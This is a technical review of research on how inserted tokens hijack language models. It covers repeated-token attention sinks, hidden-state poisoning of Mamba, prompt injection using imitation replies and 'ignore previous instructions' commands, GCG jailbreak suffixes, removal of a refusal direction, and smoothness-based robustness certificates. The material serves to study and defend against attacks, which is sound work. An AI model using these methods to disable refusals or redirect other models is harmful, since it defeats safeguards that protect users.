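Language models sometimes drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that such prompts could make ChatGPT reveal memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

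In LLaMA-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens different from the one whose query they are processing. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is distinctive and identifies it as the first. In the next layer, one or two neurons in the feed-forward block respond to this output and add very large numbers to the token's vector. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

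A long run of one word disturbs the marking. Near the end of the run, almost all the earlier tokens are copies, so averaging over them gives nearly the same result as attending to a single copy. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the vector of its last token approaches the vector that token would have on its own. The copies do not need high scores, because their combined weight grows with their number. Suppose ten tokens before the run each score 3 points above every copy. Together they have 67% of the weight after 100 copies, 17% after 1,000 and 5% after 4,000.

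The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink varied between models.

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons, the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated tokens became much shorter, which confirms that the two share a mechanism. They then wrote a patch that keeps a neuron's activity at its normal level everywhere except at the first token. In their examples, patched models went back to repeating the word. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than one percentage point in LLaMA-2, and the largest drop in any of the three models was 1.8 points.

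Exact repetition is unnecessary. Different heads in LLaMA-2's first layer handle different groups of tokens, and two tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" and "Com", can both trigger the neurons. A filter that only checks for repeated words would miss such inputs. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often inputs without exact repetition succeed, and some words never formed a sink in LLaMA-2, however often they were repeated. The first layer's detailed behaviour was also specific to that model.

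High attention weights do contribute to the failure here, but probably not by passing on new content. If the false sinks have short value vectors, as ordinary sinks do, they reduce what heads take from the rest of the text and add little of their own. The model would then lose track of the instruction without receiving another one. It is still unclear how this leads to the release of training data.

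Steepness alone also explains the failure poorly. The failure begins in the first layer, which is not sensitive enough and gives nearly the same output for a thousand copies of a word as for one.

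## Inserted tokens in models without softmax attention

Tests on recurrent networks, state space models and a simplified form of attention show that inserted tokens can also control the output of models without softmax attention, so these attacks do not require it. Few of the tests compare models that differ only in architecture, so they are better evidence that the attacks are possible than of which architecture is safest.

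In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues found short word sequences that changed text classifiers' predictions when added to the start of many different inputs. One of the classifiers was an LSTM, a recurrent network.

State space models also read tokens in order, and carry forward a fixed-size memory called the state. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) slightly changed the pixels of small photographs that such models read as a sequence. Five ordinarily trained versions classified 70% to 79% of the clean images correctly, but at most 0.5% under attack. The version with an added attention component gained the most from training on attacked images. With one common training method, it reached 44% accuracy under attack, compared with 31% to 37% for the other four. These attacks altered existing inputs and inserted nothing, so they are more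 relevant to the smoothness account than to capture.

### How a state space model overwrites its memory

Mamba is the best-known state space model for language. As Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, write its update, each entry h of the state changes at token t according to

h_t = ρ_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − ρ_t)·u_t.

Here u_t is the content the token writes, and ρ_t is the fraction of the old entry that remains. The model computes a positive step size from each token, and a larger step size makes ρ_t smaller. With ρ_t = 0.05, a single token replaces 95% of the entry.

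This has the same form as the insertion formula for attention, o′ = (1 − w)·o + w·v*, with 1 − ρ_t in place of w. But with attention, a longer text makes it harder for an inserted token to capture most of the weight. In Mamba's first layer, ρ_t depends only on the tokens at or just before position t, so a longer text does not better protect the state.

The loss is also harder to reverse. An attention layer keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so a later query can still give them weight. A state space layer keeps only its current state, so if an inserted phrase erases information from that state, later tokens cannot recover it from that layer.

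Le Mercier and colleagues calculate how long such a phrase must be. If each of its tokens keeps at most a fraction ρ of the state, L tokens keep at most ρ^L. Let m be the largest amount that one of these tokens can write. If the phrase ends with that token, its contribution exceeds what remains of the old state h once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ).

If the old state is ten times as large as m, four tokens are enough at ρ = 0.5, but 2,302 are needed at ρ = 0.999. In Mamba-2, a later version, every token shrinks the state at least slightly, so ordinary text also overwrites it eventually, but a short attack needs tokens with an unusually small ρ.

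The same shrinking limits the effect of small changes to the tokens. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) analyses a small linear classifier in which ρ is the same at every step. If an attacker changes every entry of every token by up to δ, the state moves by at most b·δ/(1 − ρ), where b measures the size of the input matrix. At ρ = 0.9 this is 10·b·δ, however long the text. Training the classifier to keep ρ below 1 raised the share of online comments with a guaranteed classification from 41% to 59%. The guarantee does not cover insertions. A smaller ρ strengthens it but also lets inserted tokens erase the state faster.

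### A test of forgetting

Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether short phrases make Mamba forget, using the abstracts of 120 machine learning papers and two true-or-false questions about each. Each prompt contained one target abstract, an inserted phrase, up to six other abstracts and then the questions about the target. They wrote seven phrases in the style of prompt injections. Some of the phrases imitate a reply from the model or tell it to disregard the earlier text. A score of 0 means guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

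The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a much larger hybrid with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, were also trained to follow instructions. These are the scores with six other abstracts and no added warnings or reminders.

| Model | No phrase | Average over seven phrases | Lowest |
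|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's average score fell by 62% in relative terms. Its accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%, while guessing would give 50%. Across all the settings tested, five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant loss of 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two caused losses of less than 2 points. When the prompt also reminded the model to remember the target abstract, the average score fell by only 40%.

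Pythia's score did not fall, but it was close to chance from the start and had little room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B to address this objection. However, SmolLM3-3B differs from Mamba in training as well as architecture, and the questions were so easy for it that it could have lost some information and still answered correctly. Jamba, which consists mostly of Mamba layers, also kept a nearly perfect score. Its attention layers may have recovered what the Mamba layers lost, or more capable models may be harder to disturb.

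Some of the phrases are instructions to forget, so Mamba might have been following them, but a further experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. An imitation reply stating that the earlier content had been deleted lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and a matching reply stating that it had been kept still lowered it by 5.4. An unrelated sentence about a lighthouse lowered it by about one point. The imitation of a reply therefore caused most of the drop. A language model may have learned from its training text that earlier material matters less once someone has replied, and a transformer could learn this too.

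The evidence that the phrases work by overwriting the state is weaker. Le Mercier and colleagues optimised strings so that Mamba's first-layer state after the abstract and the string was almost the same as after the string alone (cosine similarity above 0.998). Most of these strings did less harm than the handwritten phrases. Overwriting the first layer's state is evidently not enough to do as much harm as the phrases, probably because later layers keep their own states.

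The researchers attribute the rest of the effect to Mamba's middle layers. They report a correlation of −0.97 between the retrieval score and the length of block 29's output just after the phrase. Their published figures reproduce this value only if one of the seven phrases has a score of zero. According to the paper's appendix, this zero comes from a faulty way of reading the answers, and the corrected score is 0.275. The correlation is about −0.10 with the corrected score and −0.94 without that phrase. The middle layers may still contribute, because a string optimised to lengthen block 29's output reduced the retrieval score to 0.117.

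### Hybrids and stronger strings

Jamba withstood the handwritten phrases, but one optimised string containing a special end-of-text token reduced its score to zero. The same string also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero, while three instruction-trained transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore describe this as a mixed failure that is not specific to state space models. The result still shows that attention layers do not protect a hybrid against every string.

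Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia hybrid model with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without an inserted phrase. It scored between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the phrases and 0.683 with the seventh. It scored 0.958 with the end-of-text token.

The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2 on its own, and some raised its score. Le Mercier and colleagues then used Google's Gemini to propose new phrases and revise them based on the results. Of 95 candidates, 37 reduced the score to zero. Mamba-2 scored only 0.117 to begin with, so this was a drop from about 56% accuracy to 50% or below.

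They also measured prompt injection on three tasks, including spam detection. An attacker places an instruction in the data, either alone or after text that resembles the seven phrases. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 | 27 |
| Imitation reply | 71 | 38 | 40 |
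| Imitation reply combined with other tricks | 74 | 51 | 17 |

In the bottom row, the added text helps the attack most on Jamba and hinders it on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude from this that damage to the state makes injections more effective. The middle row supports this less clearly, because an imitation reply, which did most of the harm in Mamba, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 in both Jamba and the larger Llama, a pure transformer. The larger Llama resisted the combined text because it includes a command to ignore previous instructions, which lowered the success rate even on its own. The model may have been trained to resist this familiar attack. The experiment shows that hybrids are vulnerable to prompt injection, but does not isolate the contribution of their Mamba layers.

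### Linear attention and unlimited weights

Linear attention keeps queries, keys and values but drops the softmax. The model multiplies each value by its raw score, which can be negative and can have any size. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a one-layer model of this kind that infers a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Each example is a token containing an input x_i and its answer y_i. For a new input x, the trained model predicts

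(1/M)·Σ_i y_i·(x_iᵀ·W·x),

where M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. The answers serve as values and the products in brackets as scores.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, W is 1, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which all follow the rule y = 2x. For x = 1 the model predicts (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, which is correct. If an attacker changes the first example from (1, 2) to (197, 2), the prediction becomes (394 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 100.

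Softmax attention over the same answers could never output more than 2, because its output is a weighted average of them. In linear attention, the first example now has a weight of 197/4, or about 49, and the other examples keep the weights they had because the weights need not sum to one. The altered token dominates the output by outweighing the other examples, whereas in attention capture it also reduces their weights.

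Anwar and colleagues prove that for almost every new input, an attacker can force any prediction by changing only the input or only the answer of a single example. The result holds at every stage of training, provided the initial weights are set in a particular way.

This power depends on tokens having no size limit. If the inputs in the example above must lie between −1 and 1 and the answers between −2 and 2, replacing one of M examples moves the prediction by at most 4/M, or 0.004 for a thousand examples. In softmax attention, by contrast, the exponential can let one token of limited size outweigh a thousand others. Dropping the softmax therefore removes the limit on the output but makes it harder for a token of limited size to outweigh the others.

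Anwar and colleagues also attacked small softmax transformers trained on the same task. In an eight-layer model with 40 examples in the prompt, optimising the input of one example usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target. An attacker who could change only the answers generally had to alter several examples. Ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method for fitting a line, showed similar weaknesses, although it is not a neural network.

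Changes calculated for the linear model also spoiled the softmax models' predictions but did not move them to the intended target. Both kinds of model are therefore vulnerable, but an attack that aims for a particular target has to be calculated for each model. Anwar and colleagues attribute the linear model's weakness to the prediction method it learns, which cannot recognise and discard an outlier. They found that training the softmax models on attacked prompts made them much more robust, even when the attacker altered more examples than during training, so softmax attention does not make this kind of failure inevitable.

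### Adversarial suffixes on other language models

Retrieval and regression tasks do not test refusal, so results on them do not show whether an adversarial suffix can make a model without attention comply with a harmful request. Much of the recent work on other kinds of language model is on diffusion models, which refine a whole reply in repeated steps. Diffusion models still use attention, so this work cannot answer the question, but it does show that a suffix search can fail on a model with attention.

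*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 16% of requests against the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (Neyroud and Corley, 2026) found in a small test on another LLaDA model that added suffixes mostly failed, while changing words within the request worked more often. The loss that guided the search poorly predicted which prompts would succeed, so the failures may be due to the search rather than the model's robustness. Attacks designed for diffusion models do much better, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 97% success rate for one.

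Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran the more direct test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They used greedy coordinate gradient to find a 20-token suffix for each of 100 harmful requests to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state space model without attention layers. They ran the same search for the same number of steps on transformers of similar size. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer. Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe content, classified the replies for the first two columns, and Google's ShieldGemma classified those for the last.

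| Model | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10.5 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 41.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 6.7 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 | 0.0 | not reported |

The suffixes worked less often on Falcon-Mamba than on Mistral according to the first judge, and about equally often according to the second. Falcon-Mamba was easier to attack than the other two models, Llama and Qwen, which are transformers like Mistral. The results for plain requests come from separate experiments, so the increases from adding suffixes are approximate, but they are similar for Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, at 11.5 and 14.5 points. The three transformers differ by up to 41 points. Bosco and Srinivasan describe Llama and Qwen as more heavily trained for safety, which may matter more here than the architecture.

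The success rates of readable attacks vary similarly across models. Prefix injection, a fixed template, succeeded on 98% of requests to both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, but on only 25% of requests to Llama. It succeeded on 47.5% with RWKV-6, a recurrent language model, and on 31.7% with Zamba2-7B, a hybrid. Models without softmax attention are therefore also vulnerable to inserted text. An inserted token can reduce the attention weight on other tokens in a transformer, overwrite the state in Mamba, or outweigh the other tokens in linear attention.

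Bosco and Srinivasan computed a refusal direction in Llama, as Arditi and colleagues had done for other chat models, and used a rotation to map it to Falcon-Mamba's internal vectors. Removing the transferred direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. When they removed a random direction instead, the rate was 9.0%. Models with and without attention therefore seem to represent refusal in similar ways, and a suffix might disable refusal in either kind of model by changing the same signal.

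It is unknown whether the suffixes worked by erasing Falcon-Mamba's state. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the model still refused harmful requests when they held the step size constant, so its refusals do not depend on varying how much of the state each token erases. They did not repeat the suffix attack with a constant step size. If the attack failed in that case, that would be evidence that the suffixes rely on erasure.

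## What smoothness bounds say about attacks with tokens

Inserted text can control models with and without softmax attention, which favours an explanation that does not depend on architecture. The smoothness account is the main candidate, and part of that account is certain whenever the size of an edit can be measured. The reasoning behind the certified radius shows that a change of length ‖δ‖ can overturn an answer with margin M only if the network's average steepness between the two inputs is at least M/(√2·‖δ‖).

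### Replacing tokens

An attack that replaces tokens easily meets this requirement. If all embeddings have length 1 and are roughly orthogonal, any two are about √2 (1.41) apart, and replacing k tokens moves the input by about √(2k).

| Tokens replaced | Distance moved | Steepness an attack needs at margin 3 | Margin that rules out an attack at constant 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 20 |
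| 5 | 3.16 | 0.67 | 45 |
| 20 | 6.32 | 0.34 | 89 |

In the earlier example, a margin of 3 and a constant of 10 gave a certified radius of 0.21, which is about 15% of the distance to the nearest text that differs in one token. Certifying a single replacement would require a margin of 20, which means the chosen token would be about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up.

An attack therefore requires steepness, but any useful language model is steep enough for one. Replacing "edible" with "poisonous" in a text about mushrooms should change the answer to a question about eating them. A model that answers correctly in both cases must be steep between the two texts, so this kind of steepness does not distinguish a vulnerable model from a competent one.

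The local Lipschitz constant at the original text does not help much either. The straight line between two token embeddings passes through points that are not tokens, and a network can be flat near every embedding but steep in between. The output of such a network would barely change under small changes to the embeddings, but its answer would still change when one token replaces another.

Some certificates for transformers cover changes to a vector inside the network rather than to the input text. *WARP* (2026) corrects a text model's mistakes by changing its weights. It guarantees a robustness radius of at least γ/(2L) around each corrected example's internal vector, where γ is the margin that the correction enforces and L covers only two weight matrices and an activation function. A guarantee about text would also require a bound on how far a changed token can move the internal vector.

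Euclidean distance is not defined between inputs of different lengths, but one can compare an added suffix with harmless filler of the same length. If a model refuses a request followed by twenty neutral tokens, replacing all twenty with an adversarial suffix moves the input by 6.3. With a margin of 3, certifying that no such suffix changes the refusal requires a Lipschitz constant below 0.34.

### Training transformers with small constants

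Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how well a transformer can predict text when its Lipschitz constant has to stay small. They kept dot-product attention rather than switching to L2 attention. After every training step, they capped the largest singular value of each weight matrix at a chosen number σ, multiplied by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. They used the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum norm, which makes the cap easier to enforce.

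They also removed layer normalisation, capped the size of the embeddings and divided attention scores by d_k instead of √d_k. In a network with N blocks, each residual connection became a weighted average:

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x).

If every block has a constant of 1, so does the whole chain, whereas the bound for ordinary residual blocks doubles each time.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. LipsFormer, the earlier design by Qi and colleagues, does not limit the weights during training.

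| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.05 | 14 |
| σ = 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 3.57 | 292 |
| σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 3.28 | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 4.13 | 61 |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4 | 3.28 | 148,480 |

A loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing evenly among 156 tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing evenly among 27. The model with σ = 16 matched the ordinary one only after training on four times as much text. Small Lipschitz constants reduced performance less on an easier task. A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

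Limited attention scores may explain part of the loss in performance. The proof that attention has a constant of 1 assumes that the entries of each query and key have a root mean square of at most 1. Their dot product then lies between −d_k and d_k, and dividing it by d_k gives a score between −1 and 1. By the formula from Hahn's lemma, one token among a thousand can get at most 0.7% of the attention weight, and twenty tokens together at most 13%. A few inserted tokens could not take most of such a head's attention, but the head could not focus on one relevant word either. Newhouse and colleagues also adjusted a separate multiplier on the scores, so the exact limits in the trained model may differ.

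Even the constant of 10 gives a weaker certificate than the earlier calculation suggests, because it uses a different norm. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change in the input by the largest root mean square change in any one token, and a change in the output in the same way. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the Euclidean length of a change in the scores is √V times its root mean square, so the certified radius becomes

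M / (√(2V)·L).

With 50,000 tokens, a margin of 3 and a constant of 10, this is about 0.001. If embeddings are orthogonal and have a root mean square of 1, replacing one token and replacing all of them are both changes of size 1.41.

### Why a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is uninformative

To calculate the bound for the accurate model, Newhouse and colleagues first work out how large the activations could become in each layer. They use these limits to bound the steepness of attention, then combine the bounds from layer to layer. Each step assumes that all the earlier ones reached their limits. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was only 160, so the model operated far from this worst case.

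The bound is useless as a certificate. Even with the more favourable Euclidean formula, a margin of 3 gives a radius of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the rounding error of any number format used in neural networks. But the bound does not show that the model is weak, because the true constant could be anywhere below it. For example, if no two texts give score vectors more than 100 apart, the average steepness between two texts at a distance of 1.41 cannot exceed 71, however large the bound is.

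Dividing all the scores by 10²⁶⁴ would bring the Lipschitz constant down to 1 or less without making the model any more robust, because only the ratio of the margin to this constant matters.

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A model may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though it may cover only tiny changes to the input. They also stress that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. If a language model already complies with a harmful request, a certificate would guarantee that it keeps complying after small edits.

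The only adversarial test by Newhouse and colleagues used two small image classifiers without attention. Both had about 45% accuracy on clean images, but the bounds on their Lipschitz constants were 15.2 and 7,619. Across 2,000 images, the classifier with the smaller bound kept higher accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, and its confidence fell more gradually. This fits the idea that smoother models are more robust, although the two classifiers were also trained with different optimisers.

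Newhouse and colleagues did not attack their language models, and there seems to be no published test of a Lipschitz-constrained language model against inserted tokens. Their models have no refusal training, but the experiment by Bhargava and colleagues does not need any, because it searches for added tokens that force a chosen next token. Running it on the ordinary model and the one with σ = 16 would show whether limiting the weights makes it harder to force a token this way at equal accuracy.

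### What smooth transformers can represent

The low accuracy of the model with a constant of 10 could mean that smooth transformers cannot represent language well, or only that they are hard to train. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, address what such models can represent. Their attention layer maps a token x, which supplies the query, to

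x − η·Σ_j p_j·A·x_j, with p_j ∝ exp(xᵀ·A·x_j).

The same matrix A determines the scores and the values, and η is a step size. If x moves while the other tokens stay fixed, the layer's Jacobian is I − η·C, where I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors A·x_j under the attention weights. C corresponds to the variance that makes standard attention arbitrarily steep, but this layer subtracts a limited multiple of it. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖A·x_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that largest value, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian lies between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to x is at most 1.

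Furuya and colleagues treat the other tokens, called the context, as a distribution and measure changes to it by the Wasserstein-1 distance. They prove that the model also has a finite Lipschitz constant for these changes, but do not calculate it. An inserted token changes the context, so the constant of 1 for the query does not bound the token's effect.

Their main theorem shows that transformers of this kind can approximate any single-output function that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query and a chosen Lipschitz constant in the context. On bounded inputs, the approximation can be as close as desired, whatever the number of tokens. In principle, then, the architecture excludes only functions that are too steep. The theorem does not show that training would find a good approximation.

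Language may require a large constant for the context. Inserting "not" among a thousand tokens at a distance of 1.41 changes the context by 1.41/1,001, or 0.0014. For that change to move a score by 3, the model needs a context constant of at least 2,100. With a constant that large, an attacker's token can move the score just as much.

### Counting edits

A Lipschitz constant based on edit distance treats every insertion as a change of size 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate such constants for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Each classifier turns characters into embeddings, slides filters along the sequence, sums the results over all positions and computes class scores from the total.

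One edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E) in ERP distance, where M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A filter that reads q characters at a time uses each embedding in q outputs, so its layer multiplies the distance by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of the filter's q weight matrices. Adding over positions does not increase the distance. With one layer of filters, an edit therefore changes the margin between classes y and j by at most

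G = ‖w_y − w_j‖·M(K)·M(E),

where w_y and w_j are the final weights for the two classes. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the answer. A margin of 2.6 with G = 1 certifies two edits. An insertion moves every later character along by one, but this adds nothing to the bound because the filters treat all positions alike and the total ignores order.

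Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept G at or below 1 during training by dividing each layer's output by its constant. They also checked every possible single edit to find the true accuracy against one edit. For each collection, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. All figures are percentages. The fake-news results come from only 50 articles.

| Task | No edits | Any one edit, checked exhaustively | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
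|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| Whole film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

In news topic classification, the certificate failed to certify more than a third of the texts for which no single edit could change the prediction. However, it needs only one run of the classifier, while the exhaustive check can require testing more than 85,000 edited versions of one text.

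The training also reduces accuracy. On film-review sentences, an ordinarily trained classifier with G = 129 reached 87.2% accuracy, but the certificate covered none of the sentences. With G held at 1, accuracy fell to 66.6% and the certificate covered 7.2% of sentences. Always choosing the more common label would be 55.7% accurate.

Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified film-review sentences averaged 127 characters, and the others averaged 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute. The classifier adds up evidence over all positions, so its margin can grow with length while G stays the same.

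Abad Rocamora and colleagues say the method does not yet cover transformers because tokenisers group characters in ways that are hard to bound, transformers do poorly when each token is a single character, and attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty with tokenisers and notes that editing characters is likely to change the number of tokens.

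Counting edits in tokens avoids the first two problems. The third is less serious than it sounds, because any function with a limited range has a finite constant for edit distance. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so if a margin always lies between −100 and 100, one edit changes it by at most 200. But the constant is useful only if it is small compared with typical margins. Certifying a margin of 3 against twenty insertions requires a constant below 0.15. A constant that small may not exist, partly because an inserted token that captures an attention head can move that head's output across much of its range.

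Another approach builds a smoother classifier from any existing model. Huang and colleagues delete each token at random with probability p, classify many shortened copies of the text, and take the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) applies the resulting certificate to r inserted tokens. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all the inserted tokens, and the remaining text has the same distribution as a shortened copy of the original. So if the model classifies shortened copies of the original correctly with probability μ, it classifies shortened copies of the attacked text correctly with probability at least p^r·μ. The attack fails if p^r·μ is more than one half.

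The argument holds for any architecture and any choice of inserted tokens, but certifying against long suffixes requires a high deletion rate p. With twenty inserted tokens, p must be at least 0.966 even if μ is almost 1. On average, only three or four tokens of a 100-token request then remain, which is too few for most tasks. *AdaptDel* (2025) allows the deletion rate to vary between texts. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because μ has to be estimated from a sample of copies.

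### Counting the outputs an attacker can choose

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, explains attacks by the number of dimensions an attacker controls rather than the size of the perturbation. If a classifier has few possible answers and many input dimensions, a typical input is likely to lie close to a region for every answer. If there are many more answers than dimensions, most answers are out of reach. Language models can be used to test both cases, because a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^t possible replies of t tokens.

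Fort added freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of the first a tokens in a random context. He optimised these vectors to make the model produce a reply of t random tokens exactly. The longest reply that succeeded half the time was

t_max = κ·f·a / n.

Here f is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker controls, and n is the number of different contexts, each with its own target reply, in which the same vectors must work. The number κ depends on the model. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, so changing one token's vector could determine about the next 128 tokens. Results for twelve combinations of a, f and n fell close to the same line.

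A vector with d entries of p bits each contains d·p bits, and κ output tokens contain κ·log₂V bits. Fort calls the ratio of the two the attack resistance:

χ = d·p / (κ·log₂V).

χ is the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit. If χ were the same for all models, κ would be proportional to d.

| Model | Entries per vector, d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
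| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

Fort emphasises how little χ varies among the Pythia models, whose sizes differ by a factor of 40. But κ differs by up to a factor of three among Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, which have the same number of dimensions d. The number of dimensions roughly predicts how much control an attacker has, but training evidently matters too.

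The theory also predicts the strength of attacks that replace whole tokens. A token carries log₂V bits, about 16, while its vector in Pythia-70M has 8,192 bits. If χ were the same for both attacks, an attacker would need about 22 tokens to determine one output token. Fort's search, which chose replacements one at a time, needed about 8. The agreement is fairly good for such a simple theory, though a better search might need fewer tokens, which would widen the gap.

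Fort needed to replace about 12 tokens to force a single random token half the time. Bhargava and colleagues got a similar result on Falcon-7b, a model a hundred times larger than Fort's, succeeding 46% of the time with up to ten added tokens.

Fort's attack weakened slowly with distance. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between the altered vector and the reply made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens, a third of the original number. If every token had equal weight, the altered one would supply only 0.05% of each attention output. Its influence may have lasted because Fort always altered the start of the context, and the first token is usually an attention sink. He did not compare it with other positions.

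Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a later test in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, although their aim was to compress text. They placed one trained vector before the text and measured the longest text the model could reproduce with at least 99% accuracy. With random words, the limits for Pythia-160M, 410M and 1.4B were 65, 72 and 139 tokens, compared with Fort's 36, 70 and 128. Pythia-2.8B again did worse than Pythia-1.4B, this time on passages from books.

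Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's formula predicts. Sixteen vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. But with random words, one vector was enough for this model to reproduce 316 tokens and for Pythia-1.4B to reproduce only 139, although both models have vectors of 2,048 entries. By Fort's formula, χ is about 6 for the Llama model and 15 for the Pythia model, so a single value of χ does not hold across model families.

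Mamba-1.4B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector, the same number as Llama-3.2-1B, so this kind of control does not depend on attention. It also does not require the model to read its own output as it generates. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) found that a model could produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass from two trained vectors.

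None of these experiments limited the size of the vectors, so they show how many outputs an attacker can reach by moving any distance, not how sharply the models' outputs change with distance. They are most relevant to systems that accept vectors directly. Fort's examples are models that take in images and some models that retrieve documents.

### Budgets, suffixes and positions

Counting bits gives an estimate of how many tokens an attacker needs to get a given reply. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector's capacity depends less on a text's length than on the probability the model assigns to it. For the Llama models, one vector removed about the same amount of uncertainty from novels as from random words. By this reasoning, a compliant opening that the model would produce once in a billion attempts requires about 30 bits of control, however many words it contains. At Fort's rate of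 8.3 input bits per output bit for replaced tokens, this would take about 16 tokens.

That estimate depends on a rate measured in one model with 70 million parameters. It also conflicts with Bhargava and colleagues' finding that less likely tokens did not generally require longer prompts, though their comparison excludes targets their search failed to reach.

Based on smoothness, models with larger margins relative to their steepness should withstand more changed tokens. The image experiments support this, but nobody appears to have tested it by constraining a language model's steepness and then attacking the model with added text.

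A single Lipschitz constant cannot predict which of two suffixes will work. Every twenty-token suffix is twenty edits from the original request, and if token embeddings are at right angles to each other, every suffix that shares no token with the filler is equally far from the filler. Yet Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised suffix suppressed the refusal direction while random suffixes of the same length did not. The constant also cannot explain the effect of position. Some strings in *Beyond Suffixes* worked only when moved from the end of the request to the front, although the number of inserted tokens was the same.

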